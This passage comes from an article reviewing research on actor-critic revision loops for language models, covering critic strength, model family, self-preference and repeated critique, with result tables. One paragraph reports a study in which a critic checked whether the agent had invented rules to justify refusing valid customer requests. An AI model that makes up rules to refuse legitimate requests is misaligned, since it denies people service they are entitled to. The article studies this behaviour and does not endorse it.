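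Chen's results on GPQA may show the same thing on a larger scale. With vague critiques, GPT-5.4 scored 86.4%, compared with 89.9% in the five-answer vote without a critic. Chen attributes the weak result to distribution shift. But the critic was also GPT-5.4, so the cause can't be an unfamiliar tokenizer or another model family's style. The difference is only seven questions in a single run, and the vote had the advantage of five attempts, so there may be little to explain.

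Adding more correct guidance doesn't always help either. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasing amounts of worked reasoning for each problem. On 68% to 75% of the problems, more reasoning did not steadily raise success, and the model could solve a problem with some of it but fail with more. Some of these reversals may be luck, since a model that solves a problem half the time will succeed and fail in no particular order. The paper attributes them to a few key steps providing most of the benefit, while further steps can distract the model. If so, a thorough critique of a nearly finished solution could lead to a worse answer than a single well-chosen correction.

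### Critics trained for a particular actor

If the value of a critique depends on the actor, it makes sense to judge critics by what the actor does with their feedback. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to creative writing and research reports, which have no single right answer.

In the first comparison, the same actor received critiques of the same 1,000 drafts from a smaller critic and a larger one. In all five pairings, a judge model rated the larger critic's feedback higher, by 0.10 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. Revisions based on that feedback improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more than those based on the smaller critic's, and two of the actors followed the larger critic's feedback less closely. Using a larger actor with the same critique improved the revisions by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

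In one example, a martial-arts story, the smaller critic asked for separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and the actor made most of them. The larger critic asked for a redesign in which the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending all supported one another. The actor added a few of the symbols and left the rival out of the climax. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but gave the actor 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's. In another example, the larger critic asked for a love poem of 12 to 14 lines with a new structure, and the actor returned 17 lines.

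Kim and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the effect and caution against concluding that smaller critics are generally better. The larger critics produced slightly larger gains in every pairing.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for an actor of the same size, Qwen3-8B. For each draft, the critic wrote four critiques, and the actor revised the draft once for each. A judge model read the instruction, draft, critique and revision together and gave a score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore (for "targeted actionable improvement"). A high score required the critique to identify a real weakness, the actor to follow the critique, and the criticized part to improve. The critique and revision also had to stay faithful to the original instruction.

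The training signal for critique i was its score rᵢ relative to the other critiques of the same draft:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Training made critiques with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Each group of four critiques had the same draft and actor, so apart from chance, any difference in score came from the critique.

The researchers compared several kinds of feedback on WritingBench, a writing test, without changing the actor's weights. The first drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

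| Feedback to the actor | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's feedback on a different draft | +0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, untrained as a critic | +1.49 |
| 8B critic trained to write highly rated critiques | +1.90 |
| 8B critic trained only on whether the revision was better | +2.11 |
| 8B critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

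The small trained critic produced nearly twice the gain of an untrained critic with 15 times as many parameters. Most of the large critic's apparent benefit came from the revision itself, since the actor gained 0.97 points by revising without any critique. When given a critique meant for another draft, the actor still improved on its first draft, but by 0.42 points less than with no critique.

None of these conditions lowered the score below that of the first drafts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an actor can fail to benefit from a sound critique, but weaker evidence that a sound critique makes answers worse. Because the untrained critic differed from the others in both size and training, its result doesn't show how much matching the critic to the actor matters.

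A separate test isolated the effect of matching a critic to its actor. Kim and colleagues trained three critics in the same way, each for a different actor, then used all three to produce revisions for training Qwen3-8B. This training changed the actor's weights. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with its own critic, 2.75 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. Matching helped, but each mismatched critic still produced most of the gain. The Llama actor was from a different model family and was also the smallest of the three, so either difference could explain why its critic helped least.

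Advice fitted to some models can also work well for others. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for models that answer questions about images. A hint earned a reward of +1 if it turned a wrong answer right and −1 if it turned a right answer wrong. The hints raised the accuracy of three models from different companies by 3.8 to 7.7 points on one test, and they also helped models that were not used in the training. These models received the hints before answering, so they had no earlier answer to change. The result still counts against the idea that advice must come from the answering model's own family to be useful.

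### When the critic has trouble following the actor

Like the actor, the critic has to read text it didn't write. The best evidence that this can cause trouble comes from *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher. In one version, the student writes a solution and the teacher gives its own probability for each token. Here the teacher has to work from unfamiliar text, which reverses the older problem of a student having to do so.

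Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student start solutions to AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the lower its confidence, measured by the probability of its most likely next token. Its confidence stayed much higher when it continued from its own text. Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the decline doesn't require different model families.

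*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) reports a similar decline across 2,048 student solutions. As the student's text grew longer, the teacher spread its probability over more possible next tokens, and the student more often chose tokens outside those the teacher favored.

Both studies concern training, and neither teacher wrote a critique. A critic has to judge a solution rather than continue it, and judging may be easier. A long passage by a weak student also probably contains more mistakes than a short one, so the teacher's accuracy may have been lower because it was building on those mistakes rather than because the style was unfamiliar.

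An experiment by von Recum and colleagues suggests that style alone causes a strong reader little trouble. They had QwQ-32B take over solutions about 30% of the way through, just after one of their interventions. It reached the right answer 97.1% of the time when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the start, and 99.3% of the time when it had written the start itself. But all the models could solve these problems, and a reader is much more likely to go wrong on AIME problems.

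A critic that misreads sound but unfamiliar reasoning will report a fault that isn't there. The resulting harm has little to do with how well the actor handles text written by another model. If GLM-5.1 misread Nemotron's style, many of its critiques should contain false objections, whereas most should be true if Nemotron failed to use good advice.

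## Does a stronger critic, or one from another family, do more harm?

GLM-5.1 solved more GPQA questions than Nemotron and came from another family, so we can't tell from Nemotron's loss which difference mattered, or whether either did. Most comparisons of critics have this problem, because researchers usually swap one critic for another that differs in developer, size and training.

### What a fair test needs

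A fair test keeps the actor, tasks, first answers and prompts the same and changes only the critic. A test of strength should compare critics from the same family. A test of family should compare critics that are equally good at criticizing, which matching them on size or on their scores when working alone doesn't guarantee.

Other differences between models can look like a family effect. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) describes a code review in which models from two families each found problems that the other missed. But only one of them could run the code, and that model used about twice as many tokens. The comparison also lacked a second run of the same model to show how much its findings vary by chance. Elsewhere in the paper, two runs of one design scored 15 and 20 out of 24.

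Critics of equal ability are hard to find, but a crossed design can do without them. Take an actor and a critic from each of two families, A and B, and write s(A, B) for the score of actor A after critique by critic B. Then

family effect = ½ × [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)].

Each actor and each critic appears in the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so differences in general ability cancel. As an invented example, suppose actor A scores 70 with critic A and 74 with critic B, while actor B scores 60 with critic A and 68 with critic B. Critic B is better for both actors, but the formula gives ½ × (70 + 68 − 74 − 60) = 2, so sharing a family still adds 2 points. The method assumes that, apart from the family effect, a better critic helps both actors equally.

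### Two critics for the same actor

Chen's results contain a partial version of this test. GPT-OSS 20B received critiques from GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model in the same family, and from Gemma 4 31B, a model from another family. The table shows GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy after each round, in percent, beside the standalone score Chen lists for each critic.

| Test | Critic | Critic alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
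|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemma 4 31B | 84.3 | 68.2 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS 120B | 80.1 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| AIME | Gemma 4 31B | 89.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS 120B | 78.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Code | Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 35.7 | 36.3 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| Code | GPT-OSS 120B | 60.0 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 41.2 | 37.6 |

The worst problem with Chen's other results is the doubtful standalone score for GPT-OSS 20B. It doesn't affect this comparison, because both rows for a test have the same actor and the score cancels when we subtract one row from the other.

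Going by the best round, the critic from another family did better by two questions on GPQA and two problems on AIME, and worse by about nine programs on code. Chance could produce all of these gaps in single runs. Averaged over the four rounds, that critic was ahead by 1.7 points on both GPQA and AIME, and behind by 0.2 on code.

On GPQA, the actor did about as well with Gemma, a critic from another family, as with GPT-OSS 120B, so a difference in family isn't enough by itself to lower an actor's score by 18 points. On code, the actor apparently lost about 30 points with either critic, so family can't explain most of that loss.

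A smaller family effect is still possible. Gemma was the stronger solver on all three tests by Chen's figures, and its strength may have made up for some difficulty in communicating with the actor. The code figures are doubtful, though, and if GPT-OSS 120B is the better programmer, as NVIDIA's score for it suggests, then the stronger critic did better on every test. GLM-5.1 and Nemotron may still be a particularly bad match, but that is a much narrower claim than saying that critics from other families do harm.

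### Small outsiders against a large model criticizing itself

*Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four critics with one actor, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The actor worked as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, or as a travel planner. The critic stepped in before consequential actions, such as changing a booking or making a final recommendation. It looked for broken rules and for rules the actor had invented to justify refusing a valid request.

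The customer service columns below give the percentage of tasks completed. The travel columns give an average score out of 100, with partial credit for a suitable choice that wasn't the best one. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Critic | Shop | Airline | Travel, easy | Travel, medium | Travel, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 50.4 | 37.8 | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.7 | 49.2 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 28.6 |
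| Qwen3-4B | 72.2 | 52.8 | 42.6 | 32.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 54.0 | 45.7 | 36.1 | 34.7 |

When Claude critiqued its own answers, it scored lower than it did without a critic on the airline tasks and the hardest travel tasks. The airline drop was only three runs out of 250, so it could easily be chance. With a different self-critique method, which put example critiques in the prompt, Claude scored higher than it did without a critic on both, with 52.0% on the airline tasks and 30.7 on the hardest travel tasks.

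Critics from another family have a more consistent advantage. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B beat Claude as critics in all five columns, with Qwen3-32B ahead by 2.3 to 6.1 points. Even Qwen3-4B beat Claude in three. Claude is much larger than any of them and probably the better agent, although the paper doesn't give scores for the Qwen models working alone. So a weaker critic from another family helped more than the actor's own model did, the opposite of what both a family penalty and Chen's headroom rule would predict.

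But using the actor as its own critic is an extreme case of choosing a critic from the same family. Jiang and colleagues didn't try another Anthropic model, which might have done as well as the Qwen critics. Their clearest result on strength comes from within the Qwen3 family, where larger critics generally did better.

Training mattered at least as much as size. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on critiques from conversations in which the critic rejected or revised one of Claude's actions and Claude then succeeded. The trained critic matched or beat the untrained Qwen3-32B in every column of the results table, so a critic can learn to suit an actor from another family.

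### A swap that favored the actor's own model

*Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) reports the reverse order. Its system builds a prompt for each question from a library of short instructions. While the system is learning, a critic compares the actor's answer with the correct one and works out which instructions to change. The critic isn't used at test time, so this isn't a revision loop, but the researchers did swap critics while keeping Llama-3.1-8B as the actor.

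| Critic during learning | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, kept its original instructions | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 |

Except in the version that kept its original instructions, the critics could revise their own criteria as the system learned. The system scored higher on all six tests with the actor's own model, Llama-3.1-8B, as critic than with Qwen3-8B, by 2.9 points on average over three runs. The two models are the same size, but Qwen3-8B is the stronger solver, scoring 45.2 on these tests with a plain prompt, compared with 35.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the stronger model helped less, this experiment is better evidence of a penalty for using a critic from another family than Chen's comparison, where greater strength and better results went together.

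The critic's strength mattered more than its family. Replacing the 8B Llama critic with the 3B one lowered the score by 9.5 points, more than three times the drop from switching to Qwen. On a test of following instructions, the 3B critic did harm even though it came from the actor's own family. The actor scored 28.5% with that critic and 31.0% with a plain prompt.

A model was the best critic of itself in Nath and colleagues' experiment and the worst in Jiang and colleagues', possibly because Nath and colleagues gave the critic the correct answer. Their critic didn't have to notice a mistake that it might have made itself, so its blind spots may have mattered less and the clarity of its advice to the actor more. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the critic had to find the mistake first. Neither group tested this explanation.

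### Critics weaker than the actor

A critic can be much weaker than the actor without causing a visible loss. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paired actors with smaller critics from the same family, so only strength differed. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 71.7% alone and Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.0%. With Qwen3-1.7B's critiques, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%. Headroom is about −32 points, so Chen's rule predicts a loss. The gain is only two problems, which doesn't show that the weak critic helped, but a loss of the size Chen reports would have been obvious.

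The researchers also varied the critique, using Microsoft's Phi-4 as the actor and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the critic. Normally, each answer received its own critique. In three other conditions, they chose one critique per question and reused it for every answer to that question. The "best" critique had earlier turned a wrong answer right, the "worst" had turned a right answer wrong, and the "random" one was chosen without regard to its effect. The table shows the percentage of GPQA questions on which at least one attempt was right.

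| Critique | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Written for each answer | 52.0 | 77.3 | 90.4 |
| Best, reused | 51.5 | 80.3 | 92.4 |
| Random, reused | 52.0 | 72.2 | 87.4 |
| Worst, reused | 51.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |

With 16 attempts, the model answered one fewer question correctly with the worst critiques than with no critique. With four attempts, it answered about 13 fewer with the worst critiques, and five fewer even with random ones. The critic was the same throughout, so neither its family nor its strength can explain the difference between these rows. A critique may do harm simply because the critic wrote it about a different answer.

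This measure also misses some of the damage, because a question still counts as solved if critique spoils three right answers out of four. In the single-attempt column, which is closest to an ordinary critique loop, the weak critic raised the number of questions solved by only about three out of 198.

The same critic produced a larger gain on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where Phi-4 rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a single attempt. Phi-4 scored 68.3% even with the worst critiques, so much of the gain may have come from having a second try. Comparison with a neutral review would have shown how much. With one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should be the same. Their IFEval scores still range from 68.3% to 73.8%, so differences of a few points between them may mean little.

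### A better judge can be a less useful critic

"Stronger" can mean better at solving problems, better at judging answers, or better at helping an actor revise. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found that a critic can get better at judging answers without getting better at helping an actor revise. Their actor, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on output from its own R1 model, scored 49.2% on AIME 2025. As its own critic, it judged 71.5% of answers correctly, and revision raised its score to 52.1%. The researchers then trained a copy to imitate a larger model's critiques. The copy judged 78.9% of answers correctly, but revision with its feedback raised the actor's score to only 51.4%.

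The critic's feedback often located an error but gave no way to fix it. When the researchers rewarded critics for both correct judgments and successful revisions, the score after revision rose to 56.3%. They trained the critics from the same base model, so the improvement came from training, not from a change of model family.

Tang and colleagues also used the trained 14B critic on larger models, and here the outside critic beat self-critique. Of the 32 answers to each problem, the critic discarded those it judged wrong, and the rest went to a vote. For QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, this scored 1.5 points higher than an ordinary vote and 1.1 points higher than having QwQ discard its own wrong answers. Results for two other large models were similar.

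All three were Qwen models or descended from one, as was the critic, so this is evidence for a separately trained critic more than for one from another family. The actor also never saw the feedback, so a false alarm removed an answer from the vote but couldn't make the actor rewrite it. The experiment therefore left out the step where distribution shift would do harm.

### Why outsiders may catch more mistakes

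The main argument for an outside critic is that it makes different mistakes. If an actor gets a fact wrong, a copy of the same model will probably make the same mistake and approve the answer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. A "verifier" model accepted or rejected each answer, and they calculated how accurate the accepted answers would be if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted one. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Accepted answers are then right

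0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 82%

of the time, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9.

For the strongest models, the gain from verification was largest when the solver and verifier came from different families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when a model verified itself. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. These averages don't fully separate the effect of family from that of strength, because when the verifier came from one of the strongest families, solvers from other families were mostly weaker. Weaker solvers have more room to improve and may make more obvious mistakes.

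Other evidence suggests that using a different model matters more than choosing one from another family. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate, on a scale where 1 means two models fail on exactly the same questions and 0 means their failures are unrelated. Errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models in one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a wider gap among models that answer questions about images, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

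Models from different families don't always share fewer errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models across families reduced shared errors little or not at all. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Two good models from rival companies may well fail on the same hard questions, in which case a critic of similar ability to the actor would have less to add.

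*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, is another reason to use a different model as the critic. The bias seems to extend to other models in the same family. In one part of *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing in mixed languages, GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own texts over other families' by more than human ratings justified, and it favored texts from other GPT models by about as much. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), most models, including some of the best critics, were worse at judging their own reasoning about audio than other models' reasoning. But outside critics aren't always better. When GPT-4o answered questions about medical images in *ACT as Human* (2025), it found 160 of its own errors, and five outside critics each found between 149 and 170.

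A critic that approves too many wrong answers may also leave more right ones alone. In an invented example, a lenient critic objects to 40% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, while a strict critic objects to 80% and 12%. Suppose the actor corrects half of the wrong answers the critic objects to and spoils half of the right ones. An actor that is right half the time then gains 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the lenient critic and 17 with the strict one. An actor that is right 90% of the time gains 1.1 points with the lenient critic and loses 1.4 with the strict one. A strict critic from another family could therefore help a weak actor more than a lenient critic from the same family would, and still harm a strong actor.

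### Why their feedback may do more harm

*RealCritic* (2025) found that models turned more wrong answers into right ones when they criticized other models' solutions than when they criticized their own, but also had a higher risk of turning right answers wrong. However, the answers being criticized differed between the two conditions. A model's own mistakes are ones it tends to make, so they may be harder for it to repair.

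*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) did hold the instructions fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of Claude found 27% of the errors on average, and GPT-5.4 found 40%. But 31% of Claude's objections matched a planted error, compared with 27% of GPT-5.4's. Their overall scores, which combine the two measures, didn't differ significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another family, found fewer errors than Claude, but a slightly larger share of its objections were correct, so a critic from another family isn't necessarily stricter.

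One review from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two from Claude found 64. Mixing families may not explain the difference, because two reviews from GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude. It wrote many of its reviews in English, while the software that matched objections to errors relied partly on Korean keywords.

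A difference in model family could plausibly cause some of Song's false alarms. Outside reviewers raised 1,995 objections that matched no planted error, and a keyword search attributed only 187 of them (9%) to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool Claude had used didn't exist. An actor that accepts such a criticism will remove something that works. However, Song didn't check the classification by hand or have Claude revise anything.

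Even correct advice may also fit the actor less well when it comes from a model in another family. *CritICL* (2026), which gives a large model examples drawn from smaller models' failures, comes closest to the crossed design. It tested examples from Qwen and Llama on large models from both families. Same-family examples gave substantially larger gains for both, which is hard to explain by one family producing better examples. The advantage probably comes more from the examples' content than their style, because models in one family tend to fail in similar ways, so same-family examples warn the actor about mistakes it is prone to make. Crossing families reduced the benefit but didn't turn it into a loss, since examples from the other family still worked better than ordinary worked examples.

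## What happens when critique is repeated?

Most critique loops run for more than one round, and each extra round can fix answers that are still wrong or introduce errors into correct ones.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the start

Suppose the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d are the same in every round, and each round starts from the latest answer. If A is the share of right answers before a round, the share afterwards is

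new A = (1 − d) × A + r × (1 − A).

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that become right. The score stops moving when the losses, d × A, equal the gains, r × (1 − A). That happens at

A* = r / (r + d),

which is one minus the break-even failure rate for a single round. Subtracting A* from both sides of the first formula gives

new A − A* = (1 − r − d) × (A − A*),

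so each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − r − d. As long as r and d add up to less than 1, the score moves steadily toward the limit and never crosses it.

Suppose each round of critique repairs 30% of wrong answers (r = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (d = 0.1). Accuracy then moves toward 75%, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance. An actor that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80.4%. After enough rounds both would score about 75%, a loss of 15 points for the stronger actor. Answers keep changing even at 75%, because each round spoils 7.5% of all answers and repairs another 7.5%.

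Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model by asking language models the same question repeatedly. They measured r and d in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the real scores. For Llama3-8B, the rates hardly changed between rounds. When the researchers gave it sets of starting answers that were anywhere from 0% to 100% right, its accuracy approached the same value each time. When they asked "Are you sure?" instead, its score on GSM8K fell toward a limit below its starting point.

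Accuracy also levels off in longer runs. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model rethink its GSM8K answers. It scored 71.1% on the first attempt, 90.5% with up to 8 rounds and 90.8% with up to 64. The stronger QwQ-32B gained less on a set of competition problems, going from 85.0% to 87.5% with up to 8 rounds, and it scored only 75.0% with up to 32. Wang and colleagues recommend skipping revision when the expected starting accuracy is above the level where repeated revision settles.

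In both studies the models revised their own answers without a separate critic. The rates would probably be less stable with one.

### Why the rates change

Critique repairs the easiest errors first. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and the critic has a 50% chance of repairing each of 50 answers and a 10% chance of repairing each of the other 50. On average, the first round repairs 30. Of the 70 that remain, 45 are hard, so the second round repairs only 17. The average recovery rate has dropped from 30% to 24%, even though the chance of repairing any given answer has not changed. The disruption rate can fall in the same way, because the most fragile right answers are lost early.

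In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how many answers changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, over four rounds of critique. They used five small models, each trained to work as three separate actor–critic teams whose final answers went to a vote. The first round corrected 6.50% of the voted answers and spoiled 3.19%, which raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%. If every later round had corrected the same share of wrong answers and spoiled the same share of right ones, accuracy would have reached about 81% after four rounds, but it reached only 76.3%.

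The later rounds still changed answers. Compared with the starting answers, the share repaired grew by another 1.29 points and the share spoiled by 0.89, so new losses cancelled about 70% of the new repairs, up from about half in the first round. Results also varied by test. Between rounds 1 and 4, the gain over the starting score grew from 5.7 to 6.9 points on yes-or-no reading questions but shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

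A critic can also run out of true faults to report. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of work with five planted errors each. On average, the first review found 2.6 of the errors and raised 5.2 false objections. The model then asked questions, read the answers and reviewed the work again, adding about 0.4 true findings and 3.2 false ones. For one piece of code, six of the seven new objections were false, including style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

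In Song's experiment, nobody revised the work between reviews, so all five planted errors were still there, and the first review had missed about half of them. Song concludes that reviewers invent faults when the real ones are exhausted, but it would be more accurate to say that the reviewer ran out of errors it could find. In a working loop, the actor would also have fixed some of the errors the reviewer found, leaving the reviewer even less to report.

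The actor's own failed attempts are another problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took questions that strong open models only sometimes got right and put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the actors in Chen's study, scored 47.0% on the GPQA questions with a clean prompt, 16.9% with one wrong solution and 13.2% with two. Leading models lost much less. On AIME 2025 questions, for example, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94.2% to 90.4% with one wrong solution.

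Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their scores on most tests. In a puzzle where the player makes 24 from four numbers, their new attempts also resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts from a clean prompt. So an actor that revises a wrong answer may be less likely to succeed than one that starts again. When GPT-OSS 20B revised its own answers repeatedly, its accuracy gradually declined, while a vote over independent answers kept improving. The effect may grow in loops that, like Xi and colleagues', show the actor every earlier attempt.

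More rounds of critique help some models. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a study of Chinese grammar correction, Qwen2.5's score rose from 39.04 after one round to 46.27 after six. Some of the benefit came from repeating advice that a model had only partly followed. A version of Qwen3 trained for the task gained about two points from the first critique, after which its score only fluctuated.

### Chen's uneven scores

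If the rates are fixed and add up to less than 1, a score that starts rising keeps rising. In nine of Chen's twelve pairs of models, the score fell at least once between rounds. The table shows the scores for six of the pairs, in percent.

| Test | Actor | Alone, as listed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, low effort | 92.8 | 87.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
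| GPQA | Nemotron-3-Super | 79.2 | 56.6 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| AIME | GPT-5.4 nano, low effort | 26.7 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| AIME | Nemotron-3-Super | 90.2 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Code | GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | not given | 38.5 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| Code | Nemotron-3-Super | 78.9 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

Chen gives three plausible reasons for the falls: the critic may object to a correct step, errors may build up as the actor rewrites its solution, and feedback may become uninformative when a solution is nearly right. But Chen doesn't count how often any of these happened. Many of the falls are tiny. GPT-5.4 drops by one question in round 3, and Nemotron drops by three problems on AIME. Chen lists scores by the maximum number of rounds allowed, so a row's four scores may come from four separate runs.

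The stopping rule could produce an uneven curve by itself. Once the critic approves an answer in Chen's loop, later rounds can't make it wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic objects to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that half of all revised answers end up right. This gives the same r of 0.3 and d of 0.1 as before. An actor that starts at 90% again falls to 84% in the first round. But the critic has already approved 72 of those 84 right answers, while most of the wrong ones go back to the critic. The score recovers to 86.4% in the second round and levels off at 88%. GPT-5.4's scores on GPQA have roughly this shape, with a low first round and a recovery in the second.

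By contrast, almost all of the drop in Nemotron's code scores comes in the first round, and the scores barely change after that. With fixed rates, this happens only if r and d add up to about 1, meaning that a wrong program is about as likely to end up right as a right program is to stay right. It's hard to see why a loop that shows the actor its own program would behave like this. GPT-OSS 20B's code scores with Gemma as critic are just as flat, staying between 34.6% and 36.3%, compared with a listed standalone score of 70.0%.

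Critique could still be responsible if it broke most of the programs immediately and then changed little. A simpler explanation is that both actors would have scored far below their listed figures in Chen's set-up before any critique.

### Keeping the latest answer or the best one

Chen's loop returns the latest answer. A loop can instead replace its answer only when the new one is judged better. If that judgment is always right, d is zero and the limit becomes 100%. With r = 0.3, an actor that starts at 90% rises to 93% and then 95.1%, instead of falling to 84% and then 80.4%. Yang and colleagues saw large gains when they stopped revising as soon as an answer was right, but that requires an answer key.

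Some tasks have a built-in way to check answers. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One bad revision does little harm, but many in a row can lead the search away from a correct proof, so the system compares each new proof with the current best before accepting it.

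With a reliable check, this kind of loop can't return an answer worse than the first one, but it can return one worse than the actor would have found without the critic, because the critic may waste the attempts.

### A critic that lost to random search

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in automated machine learning, where software searches for a good way to make predictions from a table of data. Each dataset had 96 options, which combined eight types of model, four ways of transforming the data and three groups of settings. They trained and scored all 96 beforehand, so every search used the same results.

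A search lasted eight rounds. In each round, a language model read the scores of the options tried so far, gave its assessment and named the next option to try. After the last round, the search returned the option that scored best on validation data, which is set aside for making such choices. The final measure was that option's AUROC on separate test data.

The researchers compared four versions, or "arms":

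- with no critic, the search picked untried options at random;
- a second random search, with different random numbers, showed how much luck mattered;
- the real critic chose as described above;
- an "oracle" always picked the untried option with the best validation score.

A single call to the model produced both the critique and the choice, so the experiment measures how well the model guides a search, not what happens when a separate actor reads a critique.

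With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on 7 of the 8 datasets, typically by about 0.03 AUROC. On the Adult dataset, random search reached 0.93 and the critic-guided search only 0.68, a loss of 0.245. The possible gain was small, since even the oracle beat random search by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

The loss on Adult seems to depend heavily on the details of the run. Because the loop keeps its best result, a final score of 0.68 means the critic never tried a strong option in eight rounds. In another set of runs, with ten rounds, the same critic lost only 0.0002 on Adult. In a third run, it asked for step-by-step reasoning and first picked a strong option, which scored 0.930 in validation. It kept praising that type of model while proposing worse and worse options, the last of which scored 0.651. A loop that kept its latest result instead of its best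 would have returned that last option.

Du and colleagues then tried seven critics on six of the datasets. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with random search.

| Critic | Adult | Electricity | JM1 | KC1 | Bank marketing | Credit-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −0.210 | −0.064 | −0.008 | 0.000 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.245 | −0.072 | −0.080 | −0.028 | −0.007 | +0.006 |
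| Ministral 8B | +0.001 | −0.012 | −0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| Ministral 14B | +0.001 | +0.012 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.001 | +0.008 | 0.000 | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.011 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.023 | −0.007 | +0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.002 | +0.006 | +0.002 | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.001 |

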